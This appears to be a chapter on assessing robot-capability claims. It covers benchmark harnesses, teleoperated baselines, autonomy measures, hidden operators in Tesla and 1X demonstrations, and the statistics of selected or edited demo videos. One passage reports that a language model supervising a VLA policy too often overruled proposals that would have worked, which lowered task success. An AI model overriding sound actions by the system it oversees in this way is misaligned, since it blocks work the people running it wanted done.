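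Simulator feedback on whether a task is complete deserves particular suspicion. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, built a different harness for Astra and got a success rate of 26.92% on RoboDojo. When Astra judges that it has finished, it can use this harness to check whether the simulator counts the task as complete, and carry on if it doesn't. Astra often misjudged this by itself, which does little harm with this harness, but a robot in a real kitchen would have no such check.

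The right harness also differs from model to model. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues tested a cursor that a model could move over the gripper camera's image to look up what object was at that point and how far away it was. The cursor made a large difference to every model they tried it with, and raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Depth maps hardly helped these models, whereas estimated distances helped Astra a lot. Most of them did no worse after losing the earlier part of a trial from memory, but Astra improved when it could keep everything in memory.

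Using a single harness for all models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since it may suit one of them better. But letting each developer choose the harness makes it hard to tell a better model from better engineering. ARC Prize published Astra's scores from both approaches, which would work for robots as well. The gap between the scores is also informative. A model that does well only with a carefully fitted harness needs an engineer for every new job, whereas one that still works with a poor harness shows some of the adaptability that a test of general ability is meant to measure.

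Adding a specialised policy makes a score still harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues left such policies out of their harness because nobody can tell how much of a combined system's success is due to the language model. The language model can even lower the score. When Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a VLA model on the standard LIBERO tasks, every pair did worse than the VLA model alone. Mythos Preview too often overruled VLA proposals that would have worked. Yet the pairs scored far higher than the language models alone, so a report that left out the VLA model's own score would have made the supervisors look very capable.

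### The teleoperated baseline

A robot score also depends on the robot. In Berman and colleagues' tests, several language models could write a program that balanced a simulated four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, but none got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The same models were tested on both robots, so a difference in intelligence probably doesn't explain the difference in results.

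Testers can find out what a robot's hardware is capable of by having a person control it. In a teleoperated baseline, a skilled operator attempts the same task with the same robot, starting positions, time limit and definition of success. If the operator succeeds where the model fails, the hardware is adequate and the fault lies with the controller, meaning the model and its harness. If both fail, the trials are weak evidence about the model, because even a good controller might have failed with that gripper. For example, Astra's 11 failures with a plug would be strong evidence against Astra if a person using the same arms had succeeded 10 times out of 11, but almost no evidence if the person had failed every time.

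This reasoning predates the current generation of AI. In 2008, a group at Stanford University filmed a person remotely controlling PR1, a prototype household robot with two arms and a wheeled base, as it tidied a living room. The video showed that the arms and grippers of the time were good enough for simple housework. No robot could then have done the job by itself, so the missing part was an automatic controller. This makes it hard to blame hardware in general when a model in 2026 can't tidy a room with better arms. But a video shows only that success was possible, and a baseline needs to show how often the operator succeeds.

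The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a $10 million competition for remotely controlled robots, came closer to a measurement. At the final in November 2022, members of the jury operated the robots. They had not built them and had less than an hour to learn how to use them. Each operator had ten tasks to complete, including picking out a heavy canister from lighter ones, unscrewing a bolt with a power drill and finding a rough stone by touch alone. An operator using the winning system, built by team NimbRo from the University of Bonn, finished all ten in under six minutes. Operators completed all ten tasks with only four teams' systems.

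A competition of this kind is the reverse of a model benchmark, because all the robots had capable human controllers and the differences between teams came mostly from the machines and their interfaces. The winning run shows that a 2022 robot could use a drill and feel the texture of a stone when something intelligent controlled it. In the weaker runs, jury members with normal human intelligence failed at tasks they could have done with their own hands in a minute, so a failed run does not by itself show that the controller lacks general ability.

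A person's result with a robot therefore depends on more than the machine, and delay lowers it. When the picture arrives a second late, operators tend to make a small movement, stop, and wait to see what happened, which is too slow for tasks with moving objects. In the XPRIZE final the operators were at the same venue as the robots, so the results provide little evidence about control from another continent.

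Missing touch also lowers the human operator's score, since many teleoperation systems send back images but no forces. If the model gets no force readings either, both have the same handicap and the comparison remains fair. A person standing next to the robot has an advantage over a model that sees only through the robot's cameras. It is best to run the baseline both with the person beside the robot and with the person seeing only through its cameras, because the difference in scores shows how much the camera view lowers the person's performance.

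Finally, the result depends on the operator's skill. A novice may fail because the controller is unfamiliar, not because the gripper is inadequate, so the operator should practise until the results stop improving. Even then, a model may succeed at a task that no operator can do with the same robot, because it can specify a position to the millimetre and hold an arm still for an hour, which people can't do.

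### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to know why its model is bad at putting plates into a dishwasher. The team has one robot arm and two grippers of the same design, one in good condition and one with worn fingers. It runs 50 trials with each gripper and counts the plates that end up in the rack. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Controller (invented numbers) | Good gripper | Worn gripper |
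|---|---|---|
| Skilled person standing beside the arm | 48 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same person, seeing only the camera images | 36 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Model with camera images, distances and grip readings | 22 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Model with camera images only | 10 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

With the good gripper and camera images only, the model fails 40 times. The person beside the arm fails twice, so the machine can hardly be the main cause. When the person has to work from camera images, they fail on 12 more plates, for a total of 14. The model therefore fails 26 more times than a person with the same robot and the same view, and these are the failures that count against the controller. Adding distances and grip readings reduces the model's failures to 28, which shows that the harness had left out useful information. Even with that information, the model fails twice as often as a person who doesn't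 have it.

The worn gripper hides nearly all the differences in this analysis. The model places three plates and the person with the same view places seven, so the two look almost equally bad. Adding the distances and grip readings, which had saved 12 plates, now saves two. A team that owned only the worn gripper might decide that the extra readings weren't worth having, and almost none of a much better model's advantage would have shown up in its score.

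The example also shows that the model's contribution to a robot score depends on the hardware. Replacing the model with a person given the same view adds 26 plates with the good gripper but four with the worn one.

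## Teleoperation, autonomy and the degrees between them

In the dishwasher example, the team knew whether a person or a model was controlling the arm. Outsiders have to rely on the maker to tell them, and a maker who calls a robot "autonomous" may mean one of several different arrangements.

### Degrees of human control

Suppose again that a robot has to move a mug from a table to a shelf. The table below lists six arrangements, starting with the one that gives a person the most control while the robot is working.

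| Arrangement | How the mug gets to the shelf | What success shows about the software |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | A person steers the gripper the whole way | Almost nothing |
| Choosing skills or waypoints | A person selects "grasp mug" and "place on shelf", or marks points for the gripper to pass through, and software works out the movements | It can carry out single movements |
| Remote help on request | The robot works alone until it gets stuck, and then a person takes over | It can do part of the task |
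| Replay of recorded motion | The robot repeats movements that somebody recorded earlier | It can repeat movements accurately |
| Autonomy in a rehearsed scene | Software looks and decides, but its developers have practised with this mug and this shelf | It can do the task here |
| Autonomy in a held-out scene | Software looks and decides in a kitchen that is new to it and its developers | It can probably do the task elsewhere too |

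A robot that operates with less human control isn't necessarily more capable. Nobody steers a robot while it replays a recording, but it can't notice that a mug has moved. A robot that asks for help at the right moment has at least recognised a problem. The person who made the recording also determined the robot's movements in advance, so the claim that no human was controlling a robot is weak unless the maker also rules out a recording.

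The last two arrangements look identical to an onlooker, but only the held-out scene is good evidence of general ability. Figure claims its robot is autonomous in held-out scenes. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the company's September 2026 report on tests in 30 homes that the robot had never seen. The success rate was 56%, compared with 9% for the same system without prior training on videos of people. Figure counted a trial as failed if a person had to step in for safety. Figure was testing its own product, but it disclosed the setting, the success rate and a rule about human help. A stricter rule would also fail any trial in which somebody puts a dropped object back within reach.

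### Planning, movement and recovery

A robot's task involves planning what to do next, moving the body and recovering from mistakes. Different people or programs can be responsible for each, so a single label such as "teleoperated" or "autonomous" is too coarse for the whole robot.

For example, a choreographer fixes the steps of a humanoid robot's dance in advance, and engineers turn them into target positions for the joints. During the performance, software measures how far the body is tilting and adjusts the legs to keep it upright. The robot therefore balances autonomously while following a prerecorded plan. It may recover impressively from a light shove, but it will not avoid a chair left in its path.

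Robot fights combine live human planning with automatic movement. hi-tech.ua's *World's first humanoid robot duel took place in China* describes a kickboxing tournament in Hangzhou, where operators directed Unitree's G1 robots with controllers and voice commands. Nobody can steer every joint of a humanoid by voice, so the operators presumably chose the punches and software moved the joints. Calling the robots either "teleoperated" or "autonomous" would therefore leave out part of how they were controlled.

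A small amount of human help can matter most when a robot has to recover from a failure. In the earlier example of a 30-step task, a robot that succeeds at 98% of its steps finishes the task alone only about 55% of the time. If a remote operator repairs every failed step, the robot finishes practically every time, although the operator intervenes only 0.6 times per task on average (30 × 0.02).

### Measuring human control

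Suppose that a robot works for *T* hours and attempts *n* tasks. People step in *N* times, for a total of *H* hours, and they do so at least once in *k* of the tasks. This gives three measures:

interventions per hour = *N* / *T*

share of time under human control = *H* / *T*

share of tasks that needed help = *k* / *n*

A fourth measure, operators per robot, is the number of people on duty divided by the number of robots in service. The number of people should include those who only watch, because the company has to pay them too.

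These measures can give very different results. Suppose two robots each spend eight hours tidying kitchens, completing 48 ten-minute tasks. Robot A can do everything except get a secure grip, so an operator takes over for 30 seconds in every task. Robot B does 45 tasks alone and gets stuck in the other three, so an operator takes over for eight minutes in each.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Robot A | Robot B |
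|---|---|---|
| Time under human control | 24 minutes (5%) | 24 minutes (5%) |
| Interventions per hour | 6 | About 0.4 |
| Tasks that needed help | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

Both makers could truthfully advertise their robots as "95% autonomous", but without operators, Robot B would still complete 45 tasks and Robot A would complete none.

Time-based measures also make slower robots look more autonomous. If Robot A took 20 minutes per task and still needed 30 seconds of help, it would be "97.5% autonomous", and its interventions per hour would fall by half, but the share of tasks that needed help would still be 100%. That share is the most useful of the four measures for judging general ability.

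Operators per robot matters more for cost. A robot that needs a person 5% of the time seems to allow one operator for 20 robots, but the robots won't take turns asking. If each needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need it at once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.26

About a quarter of the time, at least one robot would have to wait, perhaps partway through gripping a glass, so the company would need more operators than you would expect from the 5% figure.

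### Tesla's Optimus

On October 10, 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots tended bar at an event in Burbank, California, attended by investors, analysts and fans. The robots also gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with the guests. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said Optimus would be able to babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn. He didn't mention on the webcast that people were helping the robots.

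Five days later, people familiar with the event said employees had overseen many of the interactions remotely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). They said the robots had used AI to walk without external control. One said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which was too late to get the software ready. Tesla didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

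Guests, unlike people watching the webcast, could have found out earlier by asking. One guest posted that a human was assisting the robot and said they knew because they had asked (Deseret News, 2024). Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* gives the robot's answer as "Today, I am assisted by a human." This was honest but vague, since "assisted" could describe any of the first three arrangements in the table.

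The investor Gene Munster admitted he had been fooled, but still thought the event gave a "window into the potential" of such robots. His view is reasonable if he meant the hardware's potential.

The episode made Tesla's later claims harder to believe. In October 2025 Musk said that a video of Optimus practising martial arts showed "AI, not tele-operated" movement, according to *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In December, at a Tesla event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized", an Optimus handing out water knocked over some bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. People online guessed that a hidden operator had just taken off a virtual reality (VR) headset. The cause is unknown, and Tesla again didn't immediately respond to questions. The gesture suggests that someone was controlling the robot but doesn't prove it, because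 Tesla has trained its robots on workers wearing headsets and a policy might conceivably have learned the gesture from a recording.

### 1X's NEO

The robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, on October 28, 2025, at $20,000 for early buyers. *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch statement, promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. For chores it had not learned, owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it.

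The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern published a test of NEO on the same day. In her account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025), a person in a VR headset controlled the robot, which nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt. The operator also did the talking, according to The Irish Times (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that anything as complicated as vacuuming would also need an employee with a headset.

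1X disclosed more than Tesla did in Burbank. Its launch video marked two scenes as autonomous. The reviewer Marques Brownlee gave the company credit for those labels, though he concluded that everything in Stern's test was teleoperated. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied to him that the actions marked as AI were "100% autonomous". Børnich hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026 but chose not to promise anything that didn't already work.

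Even an accurate label can suggest too much. 1X captions one scene "Put Away Dishes", but The Irish Times describes the robot collecting a cup from someone, which is a small part of that chore.

The company's written descriptions are also less clear than its video. The launch statement lists folding laundry among the tasks NEO can do at the click of a button, but the product page, 1X's *NEO*, uses laundry as its example of a job for a remote Expert. The page also says that "NEO works autonomously by default", which would be true of any robot whose maker has a person do whatever the robot can't. It says the Expert's job is to "remotely supervise" the robot, but the operator in Stern's test did everything.

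Daring Fireball called the product "nothing but a scam" and doubted that it would achieve practical autonomy. "Scam" is too strong, because 1X told buyers about the operators before they paid, but the doubt about autonomy is harder to dismiss. 1X later announced a model that it said could turn any prompt into a "fully autonomous robot action". But when it showed NEO's new hands in July 2026, engineers had programmed some of the movements beforehand or controlled them remotely, according to *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), which cites WIRED. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) called for the next demonstration to show one ordinary chore from start to finish, without help.

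In October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* reported that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a VR headset controlled it. 1X's product page doesn't state what share of chores needs a remote operator, which 1X calls an Expert. Measuring that share in customers' homes would help settle the dispute over NEO's autonomy more than another video would.

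### The humanoids at IFA 2026

In September 2026, humanoids danced, performed tai chi and did backflips at IFA, a consumer electronics fair in Berlin. *Laundry, backflips and panda suits* (Issel, 2026) also describes a SwitchBot robot that picked up clothes, put them into a washing machine and closed it, very slowly. Issel doesn't report who or what controlled the robots.

The Spanish outlet Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de IFA 2026 impresionan* (2026) reported that a person with a handheld controller was operating nearly all of the humanoid robots at IFA 2026. The organiser's summary, IFA Berlin's *IFA 2026* (2026), calls the robots that played football "autonomous machines" but doesn't describe the dancing robots as autonomous. The Rundown's *IFA’s robot runway shows hardware progress as autonomy faces a harder test* points out that the organiser's account of the show, which featured 11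 brands, doesn't establish how each routine was controlled or how consistently the robots could repeat it.

An operator with a handheld controller might steer every step or press one button to start a stored routine. A backflip is too fast for a person to steer, so software must handle at least the balancing. The charge against "nearly all" the robots could therefore be true even if much of their movement was automatic, and no individual maker can easily answer it.

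Whether a person was controlling the robot matters more for the laundry demonstration. In Artificial Analysis' simulation two months later, no language model got any clothing into the drum. If SwitchBot's robot was working alone, it did something the leading models couldn't do with a different robot. If a person was controlling it, the demonstration tested only its hands and arms.

### Legitimate uses of teleoperation

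Teleoperation is one of the main ways to teach a robot. While a person steers the arm, a computer stores each camera image with the command the person gave in response. A policy learns from these pairs of observation and action, which are scarce. Børnich defends NEO's operators on these grounds, and Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes them as teaching NEO's neural network while they do the chores. But operators collect useful data only if they handle situations that the policy can't yet manage, so recording the same easy chore repeatedly adds little.

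A company can also use teleoperation to test hardware before the software is ready, as in the teleoperated baseline, or it can sell the operator's work as a service. A customer who wants clean dishes may not care whether a person controls the robot, as long as the price is acceptable and they have agreed to let a stranger see the kitchen. NEO's owners have to consent to each remote session, according to AI News, and the lights on the robot's ears change colour while an operator is connected.

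The price of such a service limits how much human help it can include. 1X has announced a $499 monthly subscription. If an operator costs $20 an hour, that would pay for about 25 hours a month, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. A company in this position has a strong incentive to make the robot more autonomous and to overstate how autonomous it is.

### Checking for a hidden operator

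Asking is the cheapest check, and it worked with Optimus. It depends on the honesty of whoever answers.

Observers can also look for people with controls. Entrepreneur, citing the news site Electrek, reports that a Tesla employee with a signalling device was near each Optimus. But the operators were reportedly elsewhere, and an employee beside a robot may be there only to stop it in an emergency, as in the tests of Astra on real robots.

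A robot's reaction time can sometimes show that no human controlled a particular movement. People need roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and a network connection adds to this. If a robot tightens its grip on a slipping glass within a twentieth of a second, software made that correction. An operator may still be choosing which glass to pick up. A slow reaction is much weaker evidence of a human operator, because language models are often slower than people.

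A surprise request, such as putting a spoon into a shoe, immediately shows whether a robot is playing back a recording, but it doesn't reveal a human operator, who would find the request easy. A robot that handles every odd request fluently has either remarkable software or a human operator.

Cutting the network link stops a remote operator but not a recording. NEO has wifi, Bluetooth and 5G, so switching off the household router would disable only one of them. Inspectors would need a room that blocks radio signals and would have to check for cables. Cutting the link would also stop robots whose model runs in a distant data centre, as Astra does, so the check is unfair to them.

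The two checks are much stronger together. If a robot in a shielded room carries out a spoken request that nobody could have predicted, it is not being controlled by a remote operator or replaying a recording. Shielding would cut off a robot that depends on a data centre, so inspectors could instead monitor its connection and watch the computers at the other end.

Makers could also publish control logs, which record the time of every command and whether it came from a person, a stored program or a model. Anyone could then calculate the measures above. But makers write these logs themselves, so an outsider would have to check them against continuous video and network records. Contest organisers can also add their own rules on remote control. Even an accurate log of a trial leaves out what people did beforehand, such as rehearsing in the room or writing grasping routines.

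### What makers disclose

On October 28, 2026, Token Runner checked whether ten videos from six robot makers, or the makers' pages for them, stated that the robot was acting autonomously. Three did, all from Figure. One from AGIBOT was partly labelled, and five had no labels (three from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTECH). Token Runner couldn't check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. If this was the NEO launch video, it was also partly labelled, since 1X labelled two of its scenes.

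None of the ten videos indicated when a person was steering the robot, so viewers can't tell whether an unlabelled scene shows a teleoperated robot or an autonomous one whose maker didn't label it. Ten videos are too few to rank the companies, and labelling varies even within a company. Unitree labelled a post in September "Fully Autonomous" but put no such label on its launch of the H2-X robot a month later. That launch post had 14.7 million impressions on X. 1X's own post of the NEO launch video had 69 million impressions and no label in its text.

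General advertising law probably covers the worst cases. In 1965 the US Supreme Court ruled against a television advertisement that seemed to show shaving cream softening sandpaper enough to shave it. The "sandpaper" was loose sand on plexiglass. The court held that an advertiser can't present a mock-up as proof without telling viewers. This reasoning would arguably apply to a maker that offers a teleoperated robot as proof of autonomy. It is harder to apply to a maker that shows a robot at work and says nothing about who is controlling it.

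Carmakers already share a scale from the engineering association SAE International, which divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car needs no human to take over, but only under stated conditions, such as within one city. Robot makers could state their conditions too, but a household robot would need a separate rating for each chore, because it may open doors alone but need a person's help with the laundry. For the mug, an informative label might read: "The model planned and carried out all movements. Nobody intervened. We had practised in this kitchen with other mugs."

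## What a robot video is evidence of

An uncut clip of a robot putting a mug on a shelf shows that the robot did this once, but not how often it succeeds, whether it could manage another mug or another shelf, or how much time and money the attempt took. An honest label would tell viewers what controlled the robot, but not how many failed attempts came before the one they saw. The clip's value as evidence depends mostly on what its maker chose to film, keep and publish.

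### The arithmetic of selection

Newman warns that viewers of a demo video may be watching the one success in 100 attempts. Such a clip is easy to get. If a robot succeeds with probability *p* and a crew films *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one good take is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A robot that fails nine times out of ten has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, which take an hour to film at two minutes each. A robot that succeeds once in 100 attempts needs about 300 attempts, or ten hours, for a similar chance. So a crew with a free day can probably film a success at any short task that the robot manages now and then.

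Editing helps even more with long tasks. Suppose that clearing a table takes ten steps and the robot succeeds at each with a probability of 80%. It completes all ten in one go only 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. But if the crew allows up to five takes per step and joins the good ones together, a step is missing from the film only when all five takes fail. The chance of getting a complete film is then

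(1 − 0.2⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 0.997

Cutting also saves work. On average, a crew that repeats each step until it succeeds films 12 or 13 steps, whereas a crew that starts again after every failure films about 42 before it gets one perfect run. Newman mentions one very impressive demo with "a suspiciously large number of camera cuts". Viewers can't tell which cuts hide a failure, because editors also cut to change the angle or to shorten a dull scene.

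An uncut video may still have been chosen from many attempts. If the crew films 30 complete attempts at the ten-step task, it has about a 97% chance of at least one perfect take. A longer task guards against this selection better than a lack of cuts does. With 40 steps instead of ten, the chance of a perfect take in 30 attempts falls to about 0.4%.

These figures assume that each attempt is independent of the others, which isn't quite true of robots. A robot that can't see a glass mug at all will miss it 30 times out of 30, and filming more attempts won't produce a success. A selected clip of a successful attempt therefore rules out any fault that makes the task impossible for this robot in this scene.

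### How much a clip should change a viewer's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose a viewer thinks a robot is equally likely to be good (it succeeds in 90% of attempts) or poor (10%). After seeing a clip of a success, the viewer should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

P(clip | good robot) / P(clip | poor robot)

Suppose one robot succeeds on 90% of attempts and another on 10%. If the maker filmed one attempt and would have published it whatever happened, the first robot is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as likely as the second to produce a video of a success. If the maker filmed 30 attempts and published the best, both robots would almost certainly have produced such a video, and the ratio is close to 1.

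| How the maker got the clip (invented numbers) | Chance with a good robot | Chance with a poor robot | Ratio | Belief that the robot is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, published regardless | 90% | 10% | 9 | Rises from 50% to 90% |
| Best of 30 attempts | Almost 100% | 96% | 1.04 | Rises from 50% to 51% |
| Viewer thinks both equally likely | 95% | 53% | 1.8 | Rises from 50% to 64% |

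The same footage can therefore be strong evidence or almost none. Viewers usually don't know how many attempts the maker filmed, so the last row best matches their situation. For a company's promotional video, the true figure is probably closer to 51% than to 64%.

Even a heavily selected clip shows that the robot can do the task, because a robot that could never do it couldn't have produced the clip in any number of attempts. But a selected clip is poor evidence of how reliably the robot can do the task.

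A video without a count of successes and failures should make viewers more doubtful, because a maker whose robot succeeds nine times out of ten has good reason to publish that figure, but only slightly, since some makers never count. An hour of filming is enough to capture a success from a robot that fails 90% of the time, so if a company badly wants to show a certain chore and never does, its robot probably fails at it nearly every time.

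### Filters that remain in an uncut clip

Playback speed is the easiest to check. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, told Ars Technica for *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that robots are usually very slow, partly for safety, and that companies sometimes disclose that a video runs at two or four times normal speed. If they don't, viewers can time a falling object. An object that drops from a worktop 90 centimetres high takes a little over four tenths of a second to reach the floor, or about one tenth in a video played at four times normal speed.

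This check fails if the editor cuts out pauses instead of speeding up the film. Without the pauses for computation, a film of Astra's hour-long trial on a real Unitree humanoid would last six or seven minutes, and every movement would look natural. The cuts would be very hard to see because the robot is motionless before and after each one.

Arranged objects are harder to detect, because the arranging happens before the camera runs. Suppose a robot puts away a mug 95% of the time when the handle points towards its gripper and 15% of the time otherwise, and that in a real kitchen one handle in four points the right way. Its success rate in the kitchen would be

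0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.35

If someone turns every handle to an easy position before filming, the crew can publish 20 attempts in a row, uncut and unselected, and the robot will look nearly perfect. The success count would be accurate, but for an easier task than the one viewers have in mind.

Training on the filmed scene has a similar effect, and Patel advises viewers to ask about it. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that it is a lot harder for a robot to pour wine from any bottle into any glass in any room than to do a backflip in one stage demo. A single clip can't show that a robot can pour wine under such varied conditions.

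People off camera can also reset the scene. If a mug tips over and someone stands it up between takes, the robot never has to recover from its own mistake, and recovering from mistakes is a large part of housework. Tight framing hides these helpers, along with any cable that keeps a humanoid from falling and any operator in the room.

Captions can mislead as well as pictures. Unitree's launch video for its H2-X humanoid shows the robot kicking and flipping, and the company advertised a maximum endurance of about eight hours. Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* points out that this figure refers to standing time.

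A robot's human shape can also lead viewers to overestimate its abilities. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that people see a humanoid dance and assume it can do whatever a person who dances could do. He thinks many startups exploit this assumption to raise money.

### Tesla's 2016 drive and Google's 2023 duck

In 2016 Tesla published a film of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. The film opened with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* (Carpenter, 2023) describes nearly four minutes of flawless driving. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that there was "no human input at all".

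*Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes how Tesla made the film, drawing on a July 2022 deposition by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software. Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand. Drivers took over during test runs, and a car that was supposed to park itself with nobody inside hit a fence in Tesla's car park. Elluswamy answered "It does not" when asked whether the film showed the performance of the Autopilot that customers could buy at the time.

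Even if nobody touched the wheel during the drive shown in Tesla's film, viewers saw a selected run on a rehearsed route by a system that wasn't for sale. They couldn't have learned this from the film. The New York Times reported much of it in 2021 from anonymous sources, but no Tesla employee confirmed it until almost six years after the film appeared.

Google's edited video from December 2023 shows no robot, but the same editing would work just as well in a robot video. A person seems to talk to the AI model Gemini while drawing, handling objects and doing a magic trick, and Gemini seems to watch and reply immediately. Google said in the video's description that it had sped up the responses. It later confirmed to the BBC that Gemini was given still images and typed prompts, not video and speech (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*).

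The changes to the prompts matter more than the changes in speed, because the prompts contained part of the solution. When Gemini worked out what a rubber duck was made of, someone had typed in that it squeaked. In the magic trick, Gemini had to say which of three cups hid a ball after the cups had changed places, and the prompt included where the ball started. The prompt for the world map guessing game, which Gemini seems to invent in the video, described the rules and gave examples of right and wrong answers.

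Google partly disclosed its method. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) published many of the actual prompts on the day the video came out, including one that asked Gemini to interpret three pictures of a hand and added "Hint: it's a game." Google's Sissie Hsiao later insisted that the video was "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real (Fortune, 2023). That defence covers Gemini's answers but not the questions heard in the video, which viewers used to judge those answers. A robot maker could create the same mismatch by filming a spoken request to "tidy up" and giving the robot a typed list of objects and positions.

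### Fake robots and false alarms

Some robot videos contain no working robot. In 2019 the production company Corridor released a film of a robot doing military drills. A few days later the company revealed that the robot was a digitally altered actor in a suit, according to Snopes. With AI image generators, such videos no longer need an actor. *Fact check* (Steinwehr, 2026) examines an AI-generated video in which a dozen humanoids fire machine guns in front of snowy mountains. In August 2026 an AI-generated video of a race circulated as footage of the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. According to *AI-Generated Video Shared To Show a Race* (Anika K, 2026), detection tools missed it, and only the creator's confirmation settled the question. Tracing a clip to whoever first published it therefore works better than studying the pixels or running a detector.

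The existence of fakes also makes people doubt real footage. In November 2025 the Chinese company UBTECH published a video of hundreds of its Walker S2 humanoids turning their heads in unison and walking into shipping containers. Brett Adcock, the chief executive of its American competitor Figure, took the reflections of ceiling lights on the robots' heads as proof of computer-generated imagery. "The bot in front is real – everything behind it is fake," he wrote, quoted in VnExpress' *‘It is fake’*. UBTECH replied that all the footage was real and released an unedited video from a drone flying among the robots. It blamed the doubts on foreigners' poor understanding of Chinese manufacturing, according to Shenzhen Government Online, the website of the company's home city.

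Nobody has proved that UBTECH faked anything, and the drone footage is strong evidence that it didn't. But even if every robot was real, the video is evidence about UBTECH's manufacturing more than its software, because robots don't need judgement to turn their heads at the same time.

Other companies have gone further to prove that their robots are real. Xpeng employees cut open the artificial skin of the company's Iron humanoid in November 2025 to show that nobody was inside, according to VnExpress' *Chinese humanoid robot’s martial-arts demo sparks skepticism*. A month later, EngineAI labelled a martial-arts video of its T800 robot "no speed up, no AIGC, no CGI" (AIGC is AI-generated content), and released raw footage when people still doubted it. The label doesn't cover how many takes were filmed or who or what chose the movements.

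### Long and live demonstrations

Long livestreams are much harder to select or edit. Figure had humanoids sort packages at its headquarters in San Jose for more than 24 hours while people watched on X. Adcock originally aimed for eight hours of autonomous work. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that he later announced "zero failures" and more than 30,000 sorted packages, which is roughly one every three seconds.

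Luck can't explain such a run. A robot that failed on one package in 1,000 would have practically no chance of sorting 30,000 without a failure, however many times the company repeated the broadcast. Whether there were no failures depends on what Adcock meant by a failure. The roboticist Ayanna Howard pointed to packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt. If a failure means that the robots stopped working, there may well have been none. A warehouse manager would also count unreadable barcodes, and if 1% of the 30,000 packages had one, that would be 300 failures.

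Several robots also took turns during the run. Handovers are a sensible way to let robots recharge, but a company could also use them to replace a robot that was overheating or starting to make mistakes. Viewers would need to know the reason for each handover.

The livestream showed a day of flawless sorting, but it covered only one kind of job in one place that Figure controlled. In Figure's tests in 30 unfamiliar homes, the success rate was only 56%. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar surroundings alone, but someone who had watched only the livestream could hardly have predicted that rate. The home tests were much less spectacular than the livestream, but they are better evidence of general ability.

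Public events give robot makers less control over what people see. Newman values the World Humanoid Robot Games for this reason, and noticed many spectacular failures there as well as some impressive feats. Contests can also set common rules, which a company's own livestream lacks.

### Clips of failures

Unitree unveiled the H2-X on October 21, 2026, with a video of it kicking in a car door, lifting the front of a vehicle and doing a flip after jumping from a platform about four metres high. The next day, at a conference in Hangzhou, an H2-X attempted a side flip during a kung fu routine, landed badly and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

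The fall shows that the H2-X can fail at such a flip and that a bad landing can break it. No one could have learned either from the launch video. How often the robot fails is unknown, because Unitree hasn't published how many flips it attempts. The cause is also unclear. Users of the social network Weibo blamed the motion software, the rigidity of the structure or the strength of the materials, and Unitree had not commented three days after the fall.

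For people in the hall, the flip was an unselected trial, since they would have seen it whether it worked or not. People who came across it online were watching a selected clip, because a robot that loses a leg attracts far more attention than one that lands safely. As with successes, a rare outcome becomes likely over many attempts. A robot with a 1% chance of falling on each flip has a 63% chance of falling at least once in 100 flips, and people will share the fall. Selection was probably mild in this case, because the robot had been public for a day and can't have done many flips in front of an audience. But the fall is still very weak evidence about general ability, for the same reason that a perfect landing would have been.

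Clips from training sessions are more strongly selected for drama. In August 2026 a Chinese robot preparing for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) covered the crash, but no news site would have covered the laps that ended normally.

Videos of robot failures can be staged, too. A viral clip from the summer of 2026 seemed to show a Unitree G1 losing control and hitting someone in China. According to the Chinese news site Sina, an Indonesian marketing team admitted that it had staged the incident. Critics who share such clips without checking them make the same mistake as investors who believe a launch video.

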